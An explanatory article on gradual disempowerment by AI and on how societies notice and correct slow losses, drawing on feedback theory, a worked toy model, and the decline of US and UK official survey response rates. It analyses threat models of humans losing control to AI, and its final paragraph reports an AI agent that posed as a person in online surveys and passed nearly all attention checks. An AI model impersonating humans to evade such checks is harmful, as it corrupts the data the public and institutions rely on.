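# How Losing Influence Weakens a Society's Capacity to Correct Course

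## Background: gradual disempowerment and how societies correct themselves

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose control over their societies without any sudden takeover, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human work and judgment in many small steps. Disempowerment here means that people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in the systems they live under. A society's ability to notice such a loss and push back depends on statistics, expertise, news reporting, elections and organizations, all of which the same process may weaken.

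As of late 2026, AI systems hold conversations, write text and software, produce images and solve research problems in mathematics. Many work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI.

### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why large social systems serve human interests, however imperfectly. People have explicit control over these systems through voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Economies, states and cultures also cannot run without human labor and thought, so whoever runs them has a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, even where nobody can vote. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit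 influence may matter more than explicit control. It is also harder to see, since no society has ever existed without it.

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee as their example from the economy. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas all work for their own gain, and the customer has money mainly from doing paid work too. Labor has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, households would lose their wages and, as a result, much of their influence over what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into more complex jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ because it may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, including the jobs they would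 otherwise move into, and much of the argument depends on this premise.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and they can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live largely on oil revenue or similar income, as a sign of what happens when this dependence weakens. Governments that do not need to tax their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from automated surveillance and weapons would need its citizens even less.

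Culture has also always depended on people, so beliefs and customs that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that create and spread ideas among themselves would remove that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let these systems check one another, as when a state regulates a market, can carry harmful influence just as well. The tobacco industry, for example, used its economic power for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, it would relieve poverty but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer relied on them.

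Gradual disempowerment can happen in a society that still looks prosperous. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich or grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy by standard measures.

This is an argument about mechanisms, supported by historical comparisons, not a measurement of a loss that has already occurred. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the same case at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Position*, a paper labeled as advocacy for a view. They believe that people can still intervene, but they know of no concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Near the end of the longer paper, they add that the process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction" and could cause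 harms that people fail to recognize in advance. If they are right, the usual reassurance that societies adapt to new technology once the damage shows is much weaker.

### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

Course-correction is a kind of feedback. *An Introduction to Feedback* (Martin, 1997), an MIT teaching paper, defines feedback as any process in which a signal travels along a chain of causes and returns to affect itself.

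In reinforcing feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. A savings account of $1,000 at 5% interest earns $50 in the first year and $52.50 in the second, because the first year's interest now earns interest too. In balancing feedback, a change triggers a response that reduces it. When a room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the furnace, which warms the room again. Engineers also call these positive and negative feedback, but the terms don't mean good and bad; flu, for example, spreads through a classroom by positive feedback.

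Most social systems contain both reinforcing and balancing loops, and the result depends on which are stronger. Kulveit and colleagues describe a reinforcing loop in which companies profit from replacing workers, spend some of the profit on political influence, and win rules that make further replacement more profitable. Balancing loops counter this when workers who lose income organize or vote for parties that promise protection, or when reporters expose what the companies are doing. These loops work only if people can notice the harm, communicate it and act on it. The worry is that disempowerment weakens these abilities while also causing the harm they are needed to correct.

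### Government as steering

The political scientist Karl Deutsch applied this way of thinking to governments in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). Deutsch had taught at MIT alongside Norbert Wiener, whose 1948 book founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Seibel (2012), in *Berechnendes Regieren* ("calculating government"), describes Deutsch's book as the first serious attempt to bring the new information technology into the vocabulary of politics.

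Deutsch noted that the word "government" goes back to a Greek root for the art of the steersman. Someone steering a ship compares its position with its destination and corrects the course. A government likewise needs to know how far it is from its goals and what its latest measures achieved, and it must be free to change what it does. In *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, Powell (1985) used the theory to design a model of the US Congress and quoted the four quantities on which Deutsch thought success depended. A town that has to provide enough school places can illustrate them.

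| Quantity | Meaning | Example | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | How far and how fast the target moves | The town gains 300 schoolchildren a year | More load makes success less likely |
| Lag | The time between receiving information and carrying out the matching step | Four years pass between a count of children and the opening of a school | More lag makes success less likely |
| Gain | How much each corrective step actually changes | One building decision adds 100 places, or 1,000 | More gain helps up to a point, then can do harm |
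| Lead | How far an accurate prediction runs ahead of the latest information | Birth records show planners that 900 more children are coming | More lead makes success more likely |

If a town builds a school only for the children it has today, and 300 more arrive in each of the four years of construction, the school will open 1,200 places short. If planners correctly foresee 900 of the 1,200 new children, the shortfall drops to 300. As long as every planned place gets built, the shortfall is the load multiplied by the lag, minus the lead.

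Gain is the least intuitive of the four, because a stronger response sounds better but can overshoot. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* describes a car with cruise control set to 60. The car slows on a climb, and one common type of controller may compensate by running at 80 on the far side of the hill. Similarly, a town that responds to one year of overcrowded schools by building many new classrooms can end up with empty ones.

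Lag has many sources. Deutsch included the time officials need to notice a new situation, decide, consult more widely and pass on orders, and the time citizens then need to change their habits. Some of that delay is unavoidable if people are to be consulted at all. The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in June 2016 and left in January 2020. *Greater government responsiveness is paramount to maintaining stable societies*, a note in the journal EPJ B on a mathematical model by the physicist Claudius Gros, uses the departure as its example of a delayed political event.

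In these terms, AI seems first to increase load. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt. They observe that societies took decades to grow wary of spam, online radicalization and addictive social media, and expect AI to bring subtler versions of these problems faster. Better forecasting would increase lead, and AI might help provide it.

Speed and foresight are of little use to a government without spare resources. Deutsch therefore tied a government's capacity to learn to how many uncommitted resources it has relative to the responses a new problem requires. If a health agency's entire staff is busy with routine inspections, it cannot do much about an outbreak, even if it learns of it early.

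The steering analogy has limits that affect any argument built on it. Seibel recounts that political cybernetics was received enthusiastically but mostly failed because societies didn't agree on what happiness or prosperity was, the way a ship's crew usually agrees on the port. Deutsch recognized that a population's goals can also change as its culture changes. If AI came to shape what people want, a government could steer accurately toward a goal that the same people would once have rejected.

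Deutsch suspected that too much power makes a state less sensitive to the outside world, and that some great empires fell for this reason. Those in charge may also receive a clear message and not want to act on it. According to the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback*, power and politics led the authorities on the Colorado River to ignore Mexico, weaker state governments, small farmers and Indigenous peoples, so better communication alone would have changed little.

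### Input, processing and feedback

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, draw partly on Deutsch for a simpler scheme. They divide governance into three stages:

- In the input stage, people send demands and information to institutions by voting, petitioning, suing, protesting or commenting on proposed rules.
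- In the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies weigh what they have received and decide.
- In the feedback stage, institutions tell the public what they decided and why, in a form that people can understand, contest and use the next time they take part.

Here, "feedback" means only the institutions' reports back to the public, whereas in Martin's paper it means the whole loop.

Suppose residents petition an environmental agency about a foul-smelling river. The agency tests the water, hears from the factory upstream, sets a limit on its discharges and publishes the limit with its reasons. The residents can then compare the river's condition with the published limit, and go to court if the smell persists. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress the connections between the stages. An agency may log every petition but let none affect its decision. It may also make a good decision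 but explain it so obscurely that nobody can tell whether to object. The researchers acknowledge that the scheme simplifies, since much of what institutions do spans more than one stage.

AI can weaken these connections at several points. AI-written submissions can flood a public consultation, opaque systems from private suppliers can take over part of the processing, and decisions can become harder to audit. None of this requires AI to replace human labor in general. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute the damage to text and argument becoming easy to produce while careful reading still takes a lot of effort. They see this change already happening with present systems, so their case depends less on forecasts than that of Kulveit and colleagues. They also concede that institutions favored well-organized and wealthy groups long before AI, and that easier communication could allow new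 forms of participation.

### The steps of correction

To correct a slow loss, a society has to get through six steps: noticing, understanding, attending, agreeing, acting and reversing. On the river, someone has to sample the water often enough to notice a change, and someone with training has to understand where the pollutant comes from. The public and its representatives have to attend to the matter for longer than a news cycle. Enough of the residents, firms and parties have to agree on a remedy, and the agency needs the staff, money and legal authority to act on it. Finally, the damage has to be reversible, which means that the river can still recover and the town can do without whatever it gives up when the factory changes how it operates.

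These steps don't always happen in order. Protest often comes before understanding, and small-scale action sometimes produces the evidence that brings agreement. Still, the other steps can't easily make up for a missing one, and every slow step adds to Deutsch's lag.

A loss of human influence would be hard to correct at each step. Output could grow quickly while people's share of decisions shrank, so the usual economic figures might not reveal the loss. Kulveit and colleagues propose new measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. They list as an open research question how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. More engaging entertainment and AI companions could leave people with less attention for slow changes in institutions. Companies, governments and individuals would have to agree to act, even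 though each gains something from adopting AI. Limits on AI use would cost money, which would give people a reason to evade them, and a country that imposed limits alone could fall behind its rivals. Reversing the loss might be hardest, because citizens would have little bargaining power if the state no longer needed their taxes and labor.

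## The argument that each loss of influence also weakens correction

When people lose influence, they may also become less able to correct that loss. This would be a second-order feedback, because disempowerment would weaken the balancing feedback that would otherwise limit it.

In premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Correction depends on capacities that people hold, such as knowledge, money, organization and legal authority.
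2. When people lose influence, they lose some of these capacities too.
3. Correction then weakens, while the pressure that caused the loss continues.
4. Capacities take longer to rebuild than to lose.
5. Beyond some level, therefore, the loss sustains itself.

*Disempowerment spirals*, a 2025 essay, describes the same pattern in many settings. HIV destroys the immune system that would fight it. Burnout drains the energy a person needs to deal with its causes, and a toxic company drives away the talented employees who could have fixed it. The essay divides the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do), implementation and, for groups, coordination. A threat usually damages these abilities in general, which exposes the victim to other threats. For example, people with HIV can die of infections that would otherwise be minor.

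The essay also distinguishes the point of no return from the final defeat. A country that has lost the industry it needs to make weapons may be unable to win a war long before it surrenders. The essay suggests that most risks of human extinction or permanent disempowerment work this way, but concedes that it has no tight argument for this.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a related process that ends more violently. In this process, AI-driven disruptions slowly weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next.

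### A case without AI: exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described a loop of this kind in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organization can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Both normally act as balancing feedback, because lost customers and angry letters give managers a reason to improve.

Hirschman observed that the Nigerian railways were losing long-distance freight to trucks but did not improve. The first shippers to switch were those who cared most about good service and would have complained most effectively. The railway could survive their departure because the state covered its losses. He saw a similar danger in public schools. When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about education and can afford an alternative are likely to leave early, and the school loses its most demanding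 critics.

Exit doesn't always weaken voice. A believable threat to leave can make managers listen, and loyalty can keep people in an organization long enough to fight for it. The damage is greatest where the best critics can easily leave and the organization can manage without them. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would resemble the railway, since it could lose its citizens' cooperation without losing much income. But unlike the shippers, who could switch to trucks, the population of a whole country has nowhere else to go.

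### Delay, overload and sabotage

Correction can also fail for reasons that don't involve this loop. The town that opened its school 1,200 places short was slow, but it could still build schools as well as before, so it could catch up. A health agency may fall behind during an outbreak because it has too few inspectors, then return to normal once the outbreak ends. The loop begins only if the outbreak leaves the agency weaker, for example because exhausted inspectors quit and the remaining staff have more to do.

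*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models mathematically how overload turns into such a loop. Interruptions pile up until people deal with them. Some stress improves people's performance, but too much harms it. Beyond that point, a growing pile raises stress, which slows the work and makes the pile grow faster.

One of Rudolph and Repenning's cases is the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A bomb at another airport had forced both planes to divert there. The KLM crew was nearing its legal limit on working hours and faced narrow runways, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages. None of these problems was especially new. As they accumulated, the crew noticed and communicated less, and the captain finally began to take off without clearance. Rudolph and Repenning's model suggests that an accumulation of problems an organization knows how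 to solve can make it collapse. They derived the model from case studies and explored it by simulation, so it supports the logic of the mechanism but can't show how often the mechanism causes disasters.

In sabotage, someone attacks the means of response on purpose. *Disempowerment spirals* gives the example of organized criminals who take over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police. Gradual disempowerment can weaken the means of response without anyone planning it. A company that replaces its analysts with AI to save money may lose the only people who could have told it that the AI was making mistakes.

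### Objections to the premises

Correction might not have to depend on people. One argument against treating gradual disempowerment as a pressing problem, listed by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, is that advanced AI systems may help humanity deal with it if humanity avoids the other risks from AI. For example, AI could watch for trends that no official has time to follow, or draft remedies for legislators. *Disempowerment spirals* also predicts that new tools could greatly increase humanity's capacity to respond.

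However, outside help can weaken people's own abilities. The Systems Thinker's *Shifting the Burden* illustrates this with the childhood of Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer. Her parents' protection kept her from developing her abilities, which made their protection seem more necessary. AI assistance would strengthen correction only as long as people could still judge and refuse it.

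Losing influence may make people fight harder instead of leaving them less able to fight. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, centers a critique of gradual scenarios on this point, arguing that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers feedback only where it makes the risks worse and treats society as an onlooker. History suggests that people resist. The Luddites, English textile workers, attacked machinery in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America demanded protection against AI. Psychologists call the urge to restore a threatened freedom reactance. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier displaced workers.

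Kulveit and colleagues discuss voting, strikes and regulation as checks, and argue that AI would weaken them, so the claim that these scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback goes too far, at least for theirs. Jedlička's examples show that resistance is likely, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would succeed. Jedlička grants that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, and that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order. Jedlička also warns that, because of survivorship bias, the many times societies have corrected themselves are no assurance that they could do so alongside AI that outthinks them.

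Resistance also requires people to notice that they are losing something. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that they might not, because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. If AI slowly changed what people found meaningful or worth protecting, they would experience the change as wanting different things. AI use can even feel empowering, as a reader's comment on *Disempowerment spirals* points out. Someone who types a short instruction and gets back a video has achieved more than before but contributed a smaller share of the result. Still, *Memetic Capture* overstates the case when it treats cultural loss as something people can't recognize. Social media also shaped what its users wanted, but many societies still slowly grew wary of it.

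The pressure may also ease, or vary from place to place. Jedlička points out that the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger traditions of worker protection, while China's Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies deploy AI. Countries that adopted AI more slowly could preserve abilities that others lost, and perhaps help those others recover. These differences weaken the idea of a single global decline, but a ruling party that restrains AI to protect its own control doesn't give its citizens more influence.

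Finally, societies can sometimes rebuild capacity quickly. Another LessWrong reader, commenting on the same essay, says the US government neglected airport security before the attacks of September 11, 2001, then overreacted and created mass surveillance. The reader concludes that defensive systems start working once a threat does them serious damage. But the attacks were sudden and impossible to miss, and they left the government's ability to act largely intact. A slow loss of influence may never include an event that prompts a response. The new powers also went to the state, so they are a poor example of citizens regaining influence. Another comment adds that an organization often can't tell whether it can still do something until it tries, and by then it may be too late to recover the ability.

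These objections leave open whether a loss of influence becomes self-sustaining. That depends on how strongly people resist it and how much of their ability to resist they have lost.

### A small model of the loop

A simple model makes this dependence visible. Let x be the share of people's influence that they have lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Let p be the pressure, meaning the share they would lose each year if nobody resisted. People respond more strongly the more they have lost, but they can act only with the influence they still have, which is 1 − x. The yearly correction is therefore kx(1 − x), where k is the strength of the response, and the loss changes at the rate

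dx/dt = p − kx(1 − x).

Suppose k is 0.4 and p is 0.064. These values are only illustrative, and nobody has measured either one for a real society. When people have lost 20% of their influence, the correction is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.064, which equals the pressure, so the loss stays at 20%. The two are also equal at 80%, but this balance is unstable. If the loss is slightly below 80%, correction exceeds pressure and the loss shrinks toward 20%, but if it is slightly above 80%, pressure exceeds correction and people eventually lose all their influence.

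Correction peaks at 0.1 a year, when people have lost half their influence. If the pressure stays above 0.1, there is no resting point at all. Suppose that it rises to 0.12 while people have lost 20%. The loss then takes about 21 years to reach 80%. What happens if the pressure later returns to 0.064 depends on how long it stayed high:

| Years at the higher pressure | Influence lost by then | After the pressure returns to 0.064 |
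|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | The loss shrinks to 25% in about 10 years |
| 20 | 76% | The loss shrinks to 25% in about 21 years |
| 22 | 88% | The loss keeps growing until it is total |
| 25 | 100% | No influence remains with which to recover any |

After 22 years, restoring the original conditions is no longer enough for people to recover. The pressure would have to fall below about 0.043, a third less than the level at which they had once held steady. Two years earlier, they could still have recovered, though slowly.

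Suppose instead that losing influence left people's capacity to respond unchanged, so that the correction was kx. The loss would settle at 16% under the original pressure and at 30% under the higher one. It would return to 16% after the higher pressure ended, whether that pressure had lasted 25 years or 100. The self-sustaining loss in the first version therefore comes entirely from people's shrinking capacity to respond.

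In models of this form, a tipping point also requires that losing all influence destroy more than half of people's capacity to respond. If it destroyed exactly half, the correction would be kx(1 − x/2), which keeps growing as the loss grows. At a pressure of 0.12, the loss would then settle at about 37%, with no point of no return. Good evidence that disempowerment weakens correction somewhat would therefore not establish that a point of no return exists.

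The resistance that Jedlička expects would correspond to a larger k. If people pushed back twice as hard, with k at 0.8, the same pressure of 0.12 would leave them with a stable loss of about 18%. But this only moves the point of no return, to a loss of about 82%. There will still be such a point as long as capacity falls to zero when influence does.

The model also has a counterpart to Kasirzadeh's modest shock. With k at 0.4 and the pressure at 0.064, people would have to suddenly lose another 60 percentage points of their influence to move from the resting point past the threshold. At a pressure of 0.09, the resting point is about 34% and the threshold about 66%, so a sudden loss of 32 percentage points would be enough. A society could thus look stable while becoming much easier to push past the threshold.

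The model leaves out the premise that capacity takes longer to rebuild than to lose. People in the model regain capacity as soon as they regain influence, and there is still a threshold. If capacity were slow to rebuild, recovery would take longer, so the pressure would have to stay low for longer.

### Sahoo's model of institutional capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to put dates on such a threshold. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Policy myopia is the habit of prioritizing visible crises over slower, less visible dangers. Sahoo argues that AI systems built to capture attention would worsen this habit. Institutions would move money and experts from prevention to emergencies and hand more decisions to AI, until they lacked the auditors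 and experts to question it. Safeguards that depend on those people, such as a formal right to challenge an AI's decision, would then fail.

The model tracks C, the human capacity to contest and change what AI recommends:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − α).

D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, and δ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity. α is the additional rate at which capacity decays in years when it goes unused. Sahoo's baseline sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If institutions delegate every decision and never use the capacity, it therefore falls by 17% a year and halves in less than four years.

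Sahoo reports that the loss of capacity becomes irreversible after 15–20 years in the baseline, 8–12 years with faster decay and 40–50 years with slower decay. Sahoo considers the threshold robust because it appears in every case. But the equation has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can never rise. It can stay level if institutions delegate nothing and keep using it, but any lasting delegation drives it toward zero, and changing the rates changes only how soon this happens. Because capacity can't rise, the equation also can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the most ambitious package of reforms.

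The model's result depends heavily on leaving out rebuilding. If institutions rebuilt 5% of their missing capacity each year, capacity would level off at about 23% of its full value, even with complete delegation and constant disuse. At 10% a year, it would level off at about 37%. Sahoo argues that institutions wouldn't pay for rebuilding because people would have to compete with highly efficient AI systems for the money. That may be right, but the model assumes it, so the result isn't evidence for that claim.

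The decay rates have weak support as well. Sahoo cites a psychology paper titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" for the claim that complex skills fade by 10–20% a month without practice, and an essay on superintelligence and corporate capitalism for the losses when an organization's leaders change. Sahoo also converts monthly losses of 5–20% into yearly losses of 8–12%, although even 5% a month compounds to 46% a year.

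Sahoo's historical test uses the US federal budget. By Sahoo's classification, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and its share of all federal spending fell from about 86% to 52%. These figures can't all be right, because $150 billion is 86% of about $174 billion, and the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages may describe only the two categories that Sahoo compares, prevention and emergencies. Sahoo acknowledges that one country's budget over one period is limited evidence and that the decay rates are uncertain. Even if the figures were correct, a shift in spending that began with the 2008 financial crisis would reveal little about what happens when institutions delegate decisions to AI.

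## Official statistics and surveys

Noticing, the first step of correction, depends on societal sensing, meaning the statistics, surveys, reporting and research through which a society learns about its own condition. Household surveys are a large part of this because some facts go unrecorded until someone asks, such as how many people want a job and can't find one.

In the United States, the unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). BLS's *CPS Response Rates* describes a monthly sample of about 60,000 households. Interviewers contact each household eight times over 16 months and ask what members aged 15 and over did about work in one particular week. People count as unemployed if they had no job, were looking for one and could have started. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people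 divided by the number employed or unemployed.

First, though, they weight the answers. If people under 25 make up 10% of the population but only 5% of respondents, each of their answers counts double. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the British equivalent, weights by age, sex, location and whether people own or rent their homes. Weighting corrects imbalances between such groups but not within them. If unemployed 22-year-olds answer less often than employed 22-year-olds, the estimated unemployment rate will still be too low.

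### How missing answers distort a result

The response rate, r, is the share of eligible people or firms in a sample who answer. The true average for the whole sample is r × (mean of respondents) + (1 − r) × (mean of nonrespondents). Subtracting this from the respondents' mean gives the error that statisticians call nonresponse bias:

bias = (1 − r) × (mean of respondents − mean of nonrespondents).

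If unemployment is 4% among respondents and 6% among nonrespondents, a survey with a 90% response rate reports 4% when the true figure is 4.2%, an error of 0.2 percentage points. At a 64% response rate, the true figure is 4.72% and the error grows to 0.72 points.

A low response rate does not necessarily mean a large bias, because the error also depends on how much nonrespondents differ from respondents. If the gap between the two groups were only half a point, the error at a 64% response rate would be 0.18 points, slightly less than in the first case. BLS therefore warns that response rates are a poor guide to nonresponse bias. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* reports that US agencies have found little evidence of bias so far, and cites one estimate that it may not appear until response falls below 30%. That threshold can't be a general rule, because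 a wide enough gap produces a large error at any response rate below 100%. Brookings also describes an exception in the Current Population Survey, where nonresponse has pushed income estimates upward since 2020. Researchers discovered this by linking the survey to tax data, and the Census Bureau released adjusted weights.

Fewer answers also make a result less precise. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so a drop in the response rate from 90% to 64% widens it by about 19%. According to Brookings, a reported unemployment rate of 4.3% already means that the true rate is between 4.0% and 4.6%, with 90% probability. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) cites a calculation that a two-month average at current response rates is only as precise as a single month was when response was above 90%. Waiting for the second month adds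 to what Deutsch called lag.

### The US household survey

The survey's response rate was 90% in 2013 and 82% by February 2020. Miller and Pitts show that it fell to 70.2% early in the pandemic, recovered to 79% by September 2020, and then declined by more than two points a year, about twice as fast as before the pandemic.

In October 2025, a lapse in government funding stopped the Current Population Survey. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this was the first time the Labor Department had failed to publish a monthly unemployment rate. The survey's response rate in November was 64.0%, the lowest on record, compared with an average of 68.4% over the previous 12 months. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports that a change in the unemployment rate had to be at least 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant in November, up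 from 0.21 in September. The lower response rate widened the uncertainty by only 4%. The missing month contributed more, because BLS had to change its weighting and compare figures two months apart.

The shutdown may also have done lasting damage. The Census Bureau didn't send its usual letters telling households to expect a visit before November's interviews. It resumed them in December, and by February 2026 the overall response rate was back on its earlier downward trend. But Miller and Pitts found that households that joined after the shutdown were still responding less than the trend predicted in 12 of 13 comparisons. Unusually high response among households that had joined earlier masked this shortfall in the overall rate, and those households will all have left the sample by January 2027. If the pattern lasts, a six-week interruption will have left the survey weaker even after it ended,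 as the loop requires. Four months of data are too few to establish that, and many of the individual gaps could have been due to chance.

So far the statistics have held up better than the response rates. In *Federal Statistics* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the monthly jobs report. It found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) met its precision goals from 2020 to 2025, though BLS relaxed one goal during the pandemic. Studies by agency staff found that lower response had only limited effects on the household survey's accuracy. BLS had not released its equivalent studies of the employer survey, which counts jobs. GAO also noted that the government eliminated three advisory committees in 2025, which left BLS without regular advice from outside experts and users.

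### Staff, budgets and political pressure

For the American Statistical Association, Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Midyear Update*, examined the 13 main federal statistical agencies. All 13 have lost staff since January 2025, through layoffs, buyouts, dismissals of recent hires and an order to return to the office. Six have lost at least a third. These four show the range:

| Agency | Staff, fiscal 2024 | Staff, July 2026 | Change |
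|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20% |
| National Agricultural Statistics Service | 800 | 484 | −40% |
| National Center for Education Statistics | About 100 | 12 | −88% |

On July 1, 2026, seven of the agencies had acting heads and an eighth had no named head. At BLS, 12 of 36 leadership posts were vacant. Seven agencies had started hiring again, but Pierson and colleagues judge that recruitment has barely begun to offset the losses, and new recruits don't replace the lost experience. Most agencies still publish their main statistics regularly. The education center is the exception. Of its 74 studies and data tools, 25 are inactive and another 22 have ended with no plan to continue them.

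Budgets have been shrinking for much longer. Nine agencies with comparable figures lost an average of 19% of their purchasing power between 2009 and 2026, under presidents of both parties. The current administration asked for much deeper cuts for 2026, but Congress mostly refused and kept many agencies near their previous budgets, before adjusting for inflation.

Political pressure on the figures became open on August 1, 2025, when President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after BLS published a weak jobs report that revised previous months sharply downward. Trump alleged, without evidence, that the numbers had been rigged. But revisions are routine in the employer survey because some responses arrive after the first estimate. According to GAO, responses in 2024 covered about 60% of the sample in time for the first estimate and about 90% by the third. BLS first reported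 187,000 new jobs for July 2023, then revised the figure to 157,000 and later to 236,000. It settled at 148,000 after two annual comparisons with unemployment insurance records. If statisticians can lose their jobs over honest revisions, they have a reason to avoid them, and the public has a reason to doubt good news even when it is accurate.

Distrust of official statistics can make them less accurate. The final estimate of the 2025 corn harvest area differed so much from earlier ones that the Department of Agriculture ordered a review. In March 2026, only 38% of farmers answered the survey of planting plans, down from 44% a year earlier and the lowest rate ever. The chair of the Agricultural Statistics Board blamed growing distrust between farmers and the agency. Poor estimates may therefore discourage farmers from responding, which would make later estimates worse. This effect is plausible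 but unproven here, because Pierson and colleagues also mention staff cuts, weather and changed planting decisions as possible reasons for the corn error.

The agency has responded, as balancing feedback would predict. It plans to enlarge the sample for its June acreage report by about 35%, explain uncertainty in plain language, and compare its forecasts with the final crop each year. Only the explanations and the yearly comparison address the distrust. The larger sample will improve precision but won't reduce bias, because sample size doesn't appear in the bias formula.

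### How Britain repaired its survey

The response rate for the UK's Labour Force Survey fell from 36.2% in early 2020 to 16.7% in early 2024, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annex A*. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had enlarged the sample during the pandemic to make up for lost interviews, then cut it back to its old size in July 2023. The regulator concluded in its *Review of experimental Labour Market Statistics* that the cut made the quality problems worse. In October 2023, ONS stopped publishing statistics from the survey for four months. They later lost their official accreditation.

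To repair the survey, ONS returned to face-to-face interviews, paid households more to take part and hired interviewers. From January 2024, it also drew a sample 55% larger than before the pandemic. Households stay in the survey for five interviews, three months apart, so the larger sample took until early 2025 to have its full effect.

By early 2026, ONS had about 80,000 individual responses per quarter, compared with 44,000 at the low point and 84,000 in late 2019. Employment estimates were as precise as before the pandemic, but unemployment estimates were not. The number of responses recovered partly because ONS approached more households. The response rate recovered much less, and ONS puts it at 25.1% for Great Britain in early 2026. The regulator's annex lists 33.4% for that quarter, but that covers only first interviews and isn't comparable with the earlier figures.

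The survey thus recovered about 43% of the fall in its response rate in two years. On average, the rate rose almost as fast as it had fallen, which is evidence against the premise that capacity always takes longer to rebuild than to lose. But the recovery required an agency with money to spend and users who noticed that the figures were wrong. Other British surveys have had less success. Response to the Wealth and Assets Survey fell from 65% in 2014–16 to 29% in 2022–24, and response to the National Travel Survey fell from 54% in 2019 to 32% in 2024.

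Even the repaired survey is fragile. A planning error left it with too few telephone interviewers for more than five weeks in May and June 2026. ONS linked the error to the difficulty of running the old survey alongside its replacement. The effect on the main rates was minimal, but ONS admitted that it should have spotted the error sooner. The switch to the new survey will most likely happen in November 2027, according to Allwork.Space's *U.K. Delays Labor Market Survey Overhaul To 2027* (2026). Meanwhile, the figures still conflict. Curtis (2026), in *We don’t know how many people are unemployed*, points out that official unemployment fell to 4.6% in the November release while benefit claims rose and the number of employees on payrolls fell by 32,000.

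### Why people stopped answering

Refusal is the largest immediate cause of nonresponse. In early 2026, about 45% of eligible British households had refused outright, either at the current interview or an earlier one, while interviewers failed to reach another 13%. Brookings lists long questionnaires, worries about privacy and reluctance to talk to strangers as reasons. Response rates have been falling for decades in all wealthy countries, so neither AI nor the current US administration started the decline.

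Tight budgets limit what agencies can do about refusals, and the British recovery shows that more money helps. Political decisions caused the sudden US staff losses of 2025, and a budget dispute caused the gap in the October data. AI has not been shown to have played a part in any of this. If gradual disempowerment began to affect official statistics now, other causes would already have weakened them.

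### AI respondents

However, AI could corrupt the answers that surveys still get. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood tested an AI agent that filled in online questionnaires while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, questions designed to catch people who answer without reading. Westwood described language models as a potential existential threat to online survey research.

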